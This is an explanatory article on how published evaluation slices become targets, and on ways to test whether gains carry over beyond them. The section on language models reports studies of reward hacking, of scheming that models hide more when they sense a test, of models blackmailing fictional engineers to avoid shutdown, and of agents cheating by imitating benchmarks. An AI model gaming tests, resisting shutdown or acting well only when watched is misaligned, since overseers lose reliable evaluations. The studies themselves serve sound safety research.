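# Evaluation categories as training targets: what goes wrong when they are known, and whether to hide, rotate or randomise them

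## What slice scores measure and how they become targets

People who evaluate AI systems run them on a set of test cases and report the share that the system got right. Because one average can hide a failure, many evaluators also report separate scores for parts of the test set, such as questions in Swahili, X-rays from one hospital, or photographs of birds on a land background. Each part, called a slice, is defined by a stated rule, and the full set of rules is the evaluation's slice taxonomy. Slice scores help evaluators find failures and help developers repair them. But when developers know the slices in advance and are held accountable for the scores, the easiest way to improve the report may be to repair only the listed slices.

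An average score can hide poor performance on a small slice. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, 960 are in English and 40 are in Swahili. A question-answering model gets 930 of the English questions right (96.9%) and 20 of the Swahili ones (50%), for an overall score of 95%. Because Swahili makes up only 4% of the questions, the model would still score 93% if it got all of the Swahili questions wrong.

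Real gaps can be as wide. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained image classifiers on data that contained a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not in use. In their Waterbirds dataset, the shortcut is the background. Most waterbirds appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird over land. Standard training reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst combination of bird and background. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces where the task was to recognise blond hair, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. In medicine, the slices can lie inside a single diagnosis. A "lung cancer" label covers both solid and subsolid tumours, and *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports performance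 differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of this kind.

### The worst slice as a score, and as a training objective

An evaluator who wants a single number that an easy majority cannot prop up can take the lowest slice score. This is worst-group accuracy. For a classifier $f$, inputs $x$ with right answers $y$, and a taxonomy $\mathcal{G}$,

$$\mathrm{WGA}(f;\mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \Pr\left[f(x) = y \mid g\right].$$

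In the constructed example, the lowest slice score is 50%. (Researchers mostly say "group" where evaluators say "slice", and they often define groups by combining each class with an attribute, so Waterbirds has four.) Small slices make this minimum noisy. If the model's true accuracy on Swahili is 50%, its measured accuracy on 40 questions has a standard error of about 8 points.

A developer can also train on the minimum directly. Standard training looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over all training examples, where the loss $\ell$ is a penalty for wrong answers. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, puts a maximum over groups in place of the average:

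$$\hat{\theta}_{\mathrm{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat{P}_g}\left[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\right].$$

Here $\hat{P}_g$ stands for the training examples in group $g$. The inner maximum selects the group where the model does worst, and the outer minimum adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss there. In practice the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high error. The method is called "robust" because if the worst group has a low loss, the overall loss cannot exceed that level, whatever the proportions of the groups. This guarantee covers only mixtures of the groups in $\mathcal{G}$.

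Group DRO initially improved little on standard training. Large networks can fit their training data perfectly, and once the loss is near zero in every group, there is little left to gain by minimising the highest group loss. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with either method. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, worst-group accuracy under group DRO rose to 88.3% on CelebA and 86.0% on Waterbirds, while average accuracy was 3.0 and 4.1 points lower, respectively, than for fully trained standard models. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a study of hidden subgroups in medical images, still treats group DRO as the canonical worst-group objective. However, *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) found no method that consistently beat standard training across patient subpopulations.

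### The score depends on the taxonomy

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* that for any imperfect classifier, some assignment of cases to groups gives a worst-group accuracy of zero, because the errors can be put in a group of their own. In the constructed example, that group holds 50 questions, the other holds 950, and the worst-group score is 0%. Sorting the same answers from the same model by language gives 50%, and putting them all in a single slice gives 95%.

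Splitting a slice into smaller ones can lower the worst-group accuracy but never raise it, because the slice's accuracy is a weighted average of the smaller slices' accuracies, and at least one of them must be at or below that average. A lab that reports ten broad slices will therefore tend to look better than one that reports a hundred narrow ones, so worst-group accuracies are comparable only when they use the same taxonomy.

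The group of all errors isn't a legitimate subgroup, because nobody could apply its rule, "questions this model gets wrong", to a new question. Jain and colleagues reply that the subgroups people care about have some structure, which makes the problem workable. But somebody still has to decide which structures count.

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) describes a way to evaluate a model without naming slices in advance. The evaluator picks a set of attributes and a minimum share $\alpha$ of the population, and the method estimates the loss on the worst subpopulation of at least that size, including intersections that nobody listed. This helps in the paper's example of a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, because the model's errors vary far more across combinations of age and race than across either alone.

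In the constructed example, with language as the only attribute and $\alpha$ at 4%, the worst subpopulation is the Swahili questions, with 50% accuracy. When $\alpha$ is 5%, the subpopulation must also include some English questions, which raises its accuracy to 59%. If the attributes include the question and its right answer, the worst 5% is again the 50 errors, and the score is zero. This method doesn't need a list of slices, but the evaluator still has to choose the attributes and the subpopulation size.

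Taxonomies of failure have the same weakness. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) describes a classifier that sorted the failures of twelve language models into kinds by running a series of tests in a fixed order and giving each failure one label. About half of the failures fit more than one kind. Swapping the order of two tests changed which kind of failure was most common in eleven of the twelve models.

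### Who or what adapts to the score

Here, an optimiser is anything that adapts to the score. A training algorithm is the clearest example. Group DRO lowers the loss on the groups in its objective because that is all it is designed to do, and it has no intentions, honest or dishonest.

Choosing one model from many by its slice scores also optimises for those scores, perhaps more strongly than training does. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared seven training methods on four datasets, tried 50 random settings for each, and kept the model with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set. Standard training, which uses no group labels, averaged 73.5% worst-group accuracy with this selection, and 15.6 points less when models were chosen by average accuracy. Across all seven methods, the loss ranged from 10.4 to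 24.4 points. Group DRO beat standard training by 7.0 points when both were selected by worst-group accuracy, so for standard training the selection criterion mattered about twice as much as switching to group DRO. An evaluator who asks only whether a developer *trained* on the slices will miss the effect of selection.

Choosing the variant with the highest score also favours lucky results. In another constructed example, a team tests ten variants on 40 Swahili questions, and each variant has a true accuracy of 50%. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 62% on average. The team reports that score in good faith, but the model's expected score on another 40 questions is still 50%.

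A company acts on scores more slowly, when it decides which data to buy and which complaints its engineers should work on. If a published scoreboard shows one bad score, managers will send engineers to fix it. Evidence of how much such effort can raise scores comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between two anonymous answers. It produces an overall ranking rather than slice scores, but the pressure is the same. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants there before it released Llama 4. In the paper's experiment, raising the share of Arena data in training from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a competitor with models on the same leaderboard. The experiment shows what such data can do, but not what any particular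 lab did with it.

The general statement is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the idea in 1975, after central banks had adopted monetary measures as targets and the measures broke down. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces the popular wording to Strathern in 1997, and adds that in deep learning a measure is the target by definition, because training consists of improving it.

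*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind the law. Selecting on an imperfect measure also selects its noise, which is how the ten variants produced 62%. The usual relation between measure and goal may not hold at extreme scores. An intervention can break the causal link between the measure and the goal. Only the fourth mechanism requires another party with different goals, and even then that party may simply be following the incentives it was given.

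*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, where further optimising the measure does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends on the tails of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, with harm more likely when very large gaps are not too rare. Their proof belongs to a line of work that often assumed the goal and the gap to be independent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption and shows that when both have light tails, dependence does not change the nature of the effect. Evaluators rarely know the tails, so these results are more useful for explaining a collapse after it happens than for predicting it.

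The law describes a tendency, and benchmarks have stayed useful for long periods despite it. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems recalls that statisticians prescribed keeping test sets locked away, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet, and the ImageNet image benchmark still supported progress for nearly a decade. The ranking of models held up, but absolute accuracies did not carry over even between similar datasets. This offers little reassurance about slice scores, because a rule such as "at least 80% on every slice" relies on absolute accuracies. The essay also doubts that rankings are as stable for language models, which may have been trained on something like the test.

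### What the evaluator can disclose

How strongly any of these optimisers can target slice scores depends on what the developer knows. An evaluator can decide separately whether to disclose the test items, the slice definitions, and the weights or thresholds that turn slice scores into a verdict.

Keeping the items secret stops a developer from memorising the 40 Swahili questions, but a developer who knows the rule "questions in Swahili" can still train for the slice. Group DRO, for example, needs a group label on each training example, and the developer can use the rule to label its own data without seeing any test questions. A slice is published if the developer knows its rule beforehand, even if every item in it is secret. If the evaluator withholds the rule as well, the rule is a held-out slice definition. A developer who sees the items can work out the rule, since anyone who reads 40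 questions in Swahili will guess why they are there.

When everybody knows the slices, weights and thresholds affect which ones a company works on. In a size-weighted average, Swahili counts for 4% of the score, and a busy company can ignore it. Under worst-group accuracy, Swahili determines the whole score for as long as it is the lowest slice. If the pass mark for each slice is 80%, the company has no reason to improve Swahili beyond that.

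### Three ways a better score can mislead

Suppose the company publishes its Swahili slice, works on it for six months and reports that its score rose from 50% to 85%. The gain may be limited to that slice. The model may still do as badly as before on Yoruba questions, which expose the same weakness but have no slice of their own. Some car makers similarly strengthened only the side of the car that a crash test struck.

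The slice boundary may also miss the failure. The model's problem may be with questions that mix two languages rather than with Swahili itself. Its Swahili score can then rise through gains on unmixed questions while it keeps failing on mixed ones, both inside and outside the slice. Group DRO doesn't help here, because it protects only the groups it is given. In medical imaging, where evaluators usually slice by recorded attributes, *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points to failures that arise in the image signal and aren't recorded in any clinical log.

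Displacement is worse than either, because the repair causes new failures outside the tracked slices. Yoruba falls from 70% to 55% as the model adapts to Swahili. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove a limited version of this for group DRO. In any population of two or more groups, at least one group is such that, if the objective omits it, one of two things is true. Either the standard model was already optimal for the remaining groups, so the robust objective can't improve their worst case, or some optimal solution does worse on the omitted group than standard training. They stress that this is an existence result, and that not every omitted group need suffer.

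## Testing whether a gain is confined to the published slices

To find out how far the company's 35-point gain in Swahili extends, an evaluator can run the old and new models on the Swahili items behind the reported score, on fresh Swahili items written after the company finished its work, and on items from a closely related, unannounced slice. That slice could be Zulu, which belongs to the same language family.

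If the gain vanishes on the fresh Swahili items, the company has fitted the model to the original questions or picked a variant that happened to score well on them. If the gain holds on fresh Swahili items but vanishes on Zulu, the model has improved at Swahili and little else. If Zulu rises as much as Swahili, either the company repaired a weakness that the two languages share or the whole model improved.

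### Reading the three gains

Both models answer the same questions, so the evaluator can count the questions that only the new model gets right ($b$) and those that only the old model gets right ($c$). For a set of $n$ questions, the gain and its standard error are

$$\Delta = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\Delta) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

The table below uses hypothetical data in which four companies report the same 35-point gain. Each set has 400 questions, and each company's old model answers half of each set correctly. Gains are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

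| Company | Reported Swahili items | Fresh Swahili items | Unannounced Zulu items | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +35 (30 to 40) | +3 (−1 to 7) | +1 (−3 to 5) | Fitted the items |
| B | +35 (30 to 40) | +33 (28 to 38) | +2 (−2 to 6) | Fitted the slice |
| C | +35 (30 to 40) | +33 (28 to 38) | +15 (10 to 20) | Partial carry-over |
| D | +35 (30 to 40) | +33 (28 to 38) | +31 (25 to 37) | Broad gain |

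The 33-point gain, for example, comes from 150 questions newly right and 18 newly wrong, which gives a standard error of 2.8 points.

Testing the difference between the Swahili and Zulu gains is better than checking only whether the Zulu gain is above zero. Company C would pass the second check, although its Zulu gain is less than half of its Swahili gain. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two gains' squared standard errors. The difference is 18 points (11 to 25) for Company C and 2 points (−6 to 10) for Company D, so even at Company D, Zulu may have gained as much as 10 points less than Swahili. Small sets can't show whether a gain is confined to the published slices, because with 40 questions per set the interval around Company C's Zulu gain would run from −1 to 31.

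Fresh items have to be new in substance. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), which presents a small classifier for unsafe prompts, checks for overlap by finding, for each test prompt, the training prompt that shares the largest proportion of its words. In one of the pairs of separate public datasets it compared, about 10% of the test prompts had an overlap of at least 0.9 with some training prompt. If an evaluator writes "fresh" questions from the old templates, they will overlap in the same way, and Company A will look like Company B.

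The unannounced slice should plausibly share the cause of the original failure and start at a similar score. A slice that starts at 70%, like Yoruba in the earlier example, has no room for a 35-point gain. The evaluator should also choose the slice before seeing any results. Otherwise, they could easily find one language, out of dozens, that failed to improve.

A gain on Zulu doesn't prove that the Swahili work caused it. If the company moved to a larger model in the same six months, Zulu might have risen anyway. Testing the model on something remote, such as difficult mathematics in English, helps to separate the two explanations. Zulu speakers have a better model in either case, but the gain is evidence about the repair only if the Swahili work caused it.

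### The other side of the car

Car safety offers an unusually clear case, because the related slice is the other side of the same car. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, rates cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor in a series of crash tests. In 2012 it added the small overlap test, in which a car hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph with only the driver's-side quarter of its width. The impact often misses the main frame rails, so the passenger compartment absorbs most of the energy. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), only about 10% of the vehicles earned a good rating when the programme began, and 40% were rated poor.

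By June 2016, 13 manufacturers had responded with structural changes to 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating. IIHS engineers took seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and crashed them on the passenger side. *Small overlap gap* (IIHS, 2016) reports that only the Hyundai Tucson did well enough for a good rating. The Buick Encore, Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 would have been rated acceptable, the Nissan Rogue and Subaru Forester marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor.

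In the passenger-side test, the RAV4's structure was pushed up to 13 inches further into the cabin than in the driver-side test, and the door opened. In the Rogue the difference was 10 inches, and the door hinge pillar tore off. Only these two vehicles looked asymmetrical when engineers removed the bumper covers. The Forester and CX-5 looked the same on both sides, but their structure was still pushed in substantially further on the passenger side. IIHS suspected that the driver's side had stronger or slightly thicker material, which isn't visible from outside.

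Differences in structure explain only part of the gap between the ratings for the two sides. The Encore's structure performed almost identically on both sides, but it lost its good rating because a dummy's head slid between two airbags. The differences for the Tucson and the CR-V were small enough to be ordinary variation between tests. Cars are also inherently asymmetrical, since the supports for the steering wheel and pedals brace the driver's footwell. The study measures the difference in protection between the two sides of a car, rather than the improvement from an old model to a new one.

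A second comparison makes the incentive hard to dismiss. IIHS also ran its older moderate overlap test, which involves 40% of the car's width, on the passenger side of the CR-V and the RAV4. Both would have earned good ratings, with scores close to those for the driver side. Becky Mueller, the engineer who led the study, pointed out that many models are also sold in countries that drive on the left, where regulators run the moderate overlap test on what Americans call the passenger side. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and it had rated cars only on the driver side. In that test, the RAV4 protected only the driver side.

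IIHS then made the passenger side a published slice. IIHS (2017) announced the first official ratings that October. Of 13 midsize cars, ten were rated good, one acceptable and two marginal. None had the marginal or poor structure that the engineers had found among the SUVs. A good or acceptable passenger-side rating became a condition of the institute's top award for 2018. Manufacturers had probably taken the 2016 results as a warning. In The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017), Mueller says that "some manufacturers were paying attention", and that many of the cars had passenger airbags apparently designed for this test and for another that the government was considering.

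Midsize cars differ from small SUVs, but FenderBender's *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs 'Good' After Crash Tests* (2018) reports results for a later, like-for-like group. In April 2018, five of seven small SUVs earned a good passenger-side rating. By that December the rating counted towards both levels of the award (IIHS, 2018), and by 2023 virtually every vehicle the institute tested was rated good on both sides. Manufacturers had evidently been able to protect passengers, but once they knew about the passenger-side test, a good result on it no longer showed that driver-side work had carried over.

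### Score inflation in schools

Education researchers made this comparison long before machine learning had leaderboards. Daniel Koretz, who studies testing, compared scores on tests that carry consequences for schools with scores on other tests of the same subject that carry none. When scores rise only on the tests with consequences, he calls the difference score inflation.

An early study by Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement*, followed third-grade mathematics scores in a large urban district. When the district replaced its test with a different one, average scores fell by about half a school year. Within four years they had returned to the old level. The researchers then gave a sample of pupils the discarded test, and those pupils scored about half a school year below the level the district had reached when that test still counted. Pupils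 had become better at whichever test was in force, but not at mathematics in general.

Koretz and Barron (1998), in *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, compared Kentucky's scores on two tests. The state rewarded or sanctioned schools by their results on its own test, while the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test of a sample of pupils, had no consequences for schools. Fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test in two years, but did not rise on the federal one. Mathematics scores rose on both, but the state gains were roughly four times as large, a result nearer to Company C's than to Company B's.

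Two tests of the same subject rarely cover exactly the same material, so some of the difference could be real learning that the federal test didn't measure. This is a plausible explanation for a modest gap, but less so for a large reading gain that disappears entirely on another reading test. Koretz later proposed building audit items into the high-stakes test, so that evaluators don't have to find a comparable outside test.

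### Face analysis after a public audit

Gender Shades, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii (Face++) that classify faces as male or female. It split photographs of parliamentarians by gender and skin type, and named the companies. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018, 15 months after the first measurements. All three companies had released new versions. Their error rates on darker-skinned women, the group with the worst results, had dropped by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3. The gap between the best and worst groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Megvii and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM.

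Direct training on the test photographs is an unlikely explanation because the auditors had not shared them with the companies, although the published paper contained enough information for a company to rebuild the set. The scoring rule also affected the measured error rate. On its own replica of the audit, IBM counted only the answers its system gave with more than 99% confidence and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women. The auditors measured 17.0%.

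Two companies that the first audit had not named did much worse on the same group. Amazon's system got 31.4% of darker-skinned women wrong and Kairos's got 22.5% wrong. This fits the idea that companies fix the failures an audit publicises, but nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so we can't tell whether they improved less than the named companies.

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities. Earlier public audits of gender classification had covered Microsoft and Amazon but not Clarifai. On gender, the gap between the best and worst groups was 0.25 points for Microsoft, 0.50 for Amazon and 19.1 for Clarifai. Because these photographs were new, the good results for Microsoft and Amazon on the audited task were not limited to the parliamentarians used in earlier audits. Their gaps were much larger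 for age estimation, at 29.5 points for Microsoft and 29.1 for Amazon when guessing a person's age to within eight years, and darker-skinned women again had the worst results.

Raji and colleagues cautiously suggest that audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks under audit. The numbers are consistent with that but don't establish it, because they all date from October 2019 and there are no earlier age scores to show whether the age gaps had shrunk or grown. Age is also harder to classify than gender. Microsoft's system got gender right 99.9% of the time, which leaves almost no room for a gap, but age only 74.1% of the time. Clarifai, which had not been audited, also had a smaller age gap than either of the other two companies, at 11.2 points. Repeating the age test on the companies' 2017 systems would have answered the question, so evaluators have good reason to keep access to old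 versions.

### Leaving categories out of a language model's training

With language models, researchers can choose which categories to train on, so they can directly measure carry-over to other categories. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started from a small model that they had trained to be helpful but not safe. It gave harmful answers to more than 90% of the harmful requests in a standard test. They then trained copies of it on 500 helpful answers and 500 safe ones. The safe answers covered many kinds of hazard for some copies, and only harassment or only illegal acts for others.

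The researchers removed anything about weapons from the harassment examples and anything about misinformation from the illegal-acts examples, so that training would not cover the left-out categories. They tested the models trained on harassment with requests about chemical and biological hazards, and the models trained on illegal acts with requests about misinformation. They repeated the experiment with safe answers based on four sets of ethical principles.

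*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) applies a similar design to reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its trainers score it. The method trains one model to find exploits and another to detect them. The three misbehaviours it covers are sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), padding answers, and gaming the checks on code.

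The table below shows rates of harmful or misbehaving answers. The last column shows the reduction from training on a different category as a share of the reduction from training that included the tested category. For the hazard categories, the rows show the ethical principles with the lowest and highest shares.

| Trained only on | Tested on | Before | After | After training that included it | Share carried over |
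|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment (lowest) | Chemical and biological | 97.6% | 44.3% | 8.6% | 60% |
| Harassment (highest) | Chemical and biological | 97.6% | 31.9% | 13.8% | 78% |
| Illegal acts (lowest) | Misinformation | 90.7% | 24.4% | 5.2% | 78% |
| Illegal acts (highest) | Misinformation | 90.7% | 28.9% | 24.1% | 93% |
| Answer length | Sycophancy | 72.4% | 42.1% | 39.2% | 91% |
| Sycophancy | Code gaming | 61.3% | 48.2% | 21.4% | 33% |

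Carry-over can be large, and it varies widely between pairs of categories. A large share does not mean the model is safe, so the share needs to be read alongside the rates themselves. The model with the 93% share still gave harmful answers to 28.9% of misinformation requests, and its share is high only because broad training also worked poorly with those principles. In the first row, the share is 60%, but the model still helps with 44% of requests about chemical and biological hazards.

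Tests on hazard categories may also overstate how well gains carry over to other kinds of categories, because refusing is a correct response to nearly all hazards. Sycophancy and code gaming have less in common. Gains carry over better between similar coding tasks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), penalties for reward hacking in one training environment reduced it from 38% to 15% on one outside set of programming problems and from 14% to 3% on another.

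The number of published slices also seems to matter. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training). For each failure, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. They knew the benchmarks' names and the model's starting scores but never saw the test items, and they were not told about one further benchmark. This setup is close to the three-way comparison, with published slices, secret items and an unannounced slice.

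The score was a geometric mean of the improvements, so a method that failed to improve even one benchmark scored zero. For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the benchmark they didn't know about. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the result did not generalise. Beating an untrained model is a weak test, though, and the agents sometimes tried to fit the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs for cheating, which included building training data to imitate a benchmark.

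The best-known experiment of this kind concerns scheming, where a model pursues its own goals while hiding this from its developers. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports the experiment, which Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues ran for OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for scheming. They taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason from written principles against covert action, such as lying about a task or secretly sabotaging it. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations with more than 180 scenarios that differed from those used in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

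These reductions on unfamiliar tests are larger than any in the table, but some of the improvement may come from the models recognising that they are being tested. The trained models more often remarked in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself lowers the rate of covert action. The three-way comparison can't remove this problem, because published items, fresh items and unannounced slices are all tests. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test will improve on all three, and some of that gain may not reach ordinary use.

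Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, got the opposite result. Some of its models had blackmailed fictional engineers in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic first trained on thousands of similar scenarios in which the model behaves well, which reduced misaligned behaviour on the tests from 22% to 15%. Adding the model's ethical reasons to the answers reduced it to 3%, and a larger training set reduced it to about 1%. But this training, which closely resembled the tests, did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits.

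A different dataset matched the improvement with about 1/28 as much data. Its examples look little like the test, because a *user* faces the ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The model trained on it also did better on a broader audit than the models trained on imitations of the test.

Narrow training carried over for Del Pinal and colleagues but not here. One plausible reason is that the models had different starting points. When a model with no safety training is first trained to refuse harmful requests, its answers improve almost everywhere. Claude had already had that training, and its remaining problems were harder to fix by example.

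### When a narrow gain is enough

A developer whose gain turns out to be narrow can fairly reply that it is still a gain. The three named companies' systems made fewer errors on darker-skinned women, whatever happened on other tasks, and their overall accuracy also improved. If the developer's model now answers 85% of Swahili questions correctly, Swahili speakers are better off even if Zulu speakers are not.

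Data on driver deaths support the reply. In a study of frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020, drivers of cars with a good small overlap rating were 12% less likely to be killed than drivers of cars with a poor one, after adjustment for vehicle type, weight and driver demographics. IIHS expects the effect to be larger in the crashes that the test imitates, but those crashes can't be identified in the federal data. The narrowness was also partly deliberate. David Zuby, then the institute's chief research officer, said that the institute had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles sooner. Starting there made sense because the passenger seat is often empty.

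That defence depends on a second step, and four years after the test began, manufacturers were selling the RAV4 and the Rogue with only the first step taken. More than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in US frontal crashes in 2014, though IIHS doesn't say how many died in small overlap crashes. A new test brought about the second step. A developer who calls a narrow gain a first step should therefore be able to say what the next step is and by when an evaluator can check it. The narrow gain also has to be a gain overall, which it may not be if the repair has caused failures elsewhere.

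The reply is much weaker when the slice is a sample of a broader problem. Anthropic's researchers think it sensible to train directly against a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak, because the slice is then the whole problem. They treat the blackmail scenarios as a sample of a much broader failure. Training on the sample improves the score but leaves most of the failure in place and makes it harder to detect, so the developer may end up worse informed than before. An evaluator who uses a slice as a sample should base the verdict on the unannounced set, and use the published score only to confirm that the developer fixed what it said it would fix.

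## Checking whether the category boundaries capture the failure

A slice score averages over the cases in one category. If a failure is spread across several categories, every slice can pass while users keep encountering it.

A constructed test has 400 questions, 100 for each combination of language (Swahili or Zulu) and topic (health or farming). The table gives the model's error rates.

| | Health | Farming | Both topics |
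|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| Zulu | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| Both languages | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If the slices are the two languages and the two topics and the pass mark is 80%, all four slices pass, but the model still gets two in five Swahili farming questions wrong. Scoring the four language-topic combinations separately lowers worst-group accuracy from 80% to 60% for the same answers. A company could get this result without trying to game the evaluation, by buying data on Swahili health and Zulu farming because those were the easiest to find.

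The four published scores would also be the same if every cell had a 20% error rate, or if the cells had 10%, 30%, 30% and 10%. In a table with $r$ rows and $c$ columns, the row and column averages leave $(r-1)(c-1)$ cells free to vary. With ten languages and ten topics, that is 81 cells out of 100.

### Fairness gerrymandering

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe the same pattern in decisions about people. If race and gender each split a population in half, independently of each other, a classifier that accepts only black men and white women accepts half of each gender and half of each race, but rejects every black woman. They call this "fairness gerrymandering", whether or not anybody intended it.

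Their remedy is to require fairness for every group in a large class $\mathcal{G}$, such as all combinations of the protected attributes. One version concerns false positives, cases whose true label is negative but which the classifier $D$ marks as positive. A classifier is $\gamma$-fair if every group $g$ in the class satisfies

$$\Pr[x \in g,\; y = 0] \;\cdot\; \left|\mathrm{FP}(D) - \mathrm{FP}(D,g)\right| \;\le\; \gamma,$$

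where $\mathrm{FP}(D)$ is the overall false positive rate and $\mathrm{FP}(D,g)$ is the rate within the group. The first factor is the group's size and the second is its gap from the overall rate.

The same formula works for ordinary error rates if a group's size is its share of all cases. A cell in the language table has a size of 0.25 and a gap of 0.20, which gives 0.05. The Swahili slice in the report's first example has 4% of the questions and a 50% error rate, against 5% overall, which gives 0.018. Even if the model got every Swahili question wrong, the figure would be only 0.037, so a limit of 0.04 could never catch that slice.

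The size weight is there because estimated rates for very small groups are unreliable. An evaluator who has to protect a small group should limit the unweighted gap for every slice above a minimum size, and collect enough cases to measure that gap.

### Why no auditor can promise to find the bad group

An auditor can check a short list of groups with one estimate per group. With many attributes, there are too many groups to check one by one, so the auditor has to search. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is as hard as weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that does somewhat better than guessing whenever the class of rules being considered contains a good one, without assuming that any rule is perfect.

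The proof treats the classifier's decisions as something to predict from the protected attributes alone. Suppose the classifier accepts half of the population. Then finding an unfair group is equivalent, up to a factor of two, to finding a rule that predicts the decisions better than guessing. If some group violates the fairness limit by $\gamma$ (its size times its gap in acceptance rate), then membership or non-membership of that group predicts the decisions with an accuracy of at least $1/2 + \gamma$. Conversely, if a rule predicts the decisions with accuracy $1/2 + \gamma$, then either the group it picks out or everybody else has a violation of at least $\gamma/2$.

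In the example, black men are a quarter of the population, and the classifier accepts all of them rather than half, so the violation is 0.125. The rule "accepts black men only" predicts 75% of the decisions. The same argument applies to false positives, using only the cases whose true label is negative.

Weak agnostic learning is hard even for simple kinds of rule, such as "A and B and C" or a weighted sum with a cut-off. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time for some populations.

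This means no search over such a class is guaranteed both to finish in reasonable time and to find a bad group if there is one. If an auditor does find a bad group, it is easy to confirm on fresh cases. Finding none is much weaker evidence, and its value depends on the attributes, rules and algorithm used. An auditor who reports "no unfair subgroup found" should name all three.

The hardness result concerns the worst case. An auditor with four yes-or-no attributes can check all 16 combinations. Ordinary learning algorithms also do well on many real datasets despite similar hardness results, and an algorithm that can learn to predict the decisions on a dataset can also audit them there.

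Kearns and colleagues make the same search part of training by setting up a game between two algorithms. In each round, the learner picks the classifier with the lowest sum of prediction error and fairness penalties, and the auditor finds the group with the largest violation and puts the whole penalty on it. Over many rounds, the average of their choices approaches an equilibrium, which gives a randomised mixture of classifiers with nearly the lowest error the fairness limit allows. The guarantee assumes each algorithm can solve its learning problem exactly, which the hardness result rules out in general.

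They tried the game on records of 1,994 US communities, using 122 features to predict which were in the top 30% for violent crime. The auditor could form groups from any weighted sum of 18 attributes, most of them racial statistics. Always predicting low crime gives an error of 30%. The trained classifiers ranged from 21% error with no measured unfairness to 12% error with an unfairness of 0.025. A group with a quarter of the weight and a false positive rate 10 points from the overall rate would produce an unfairness of 0.025.

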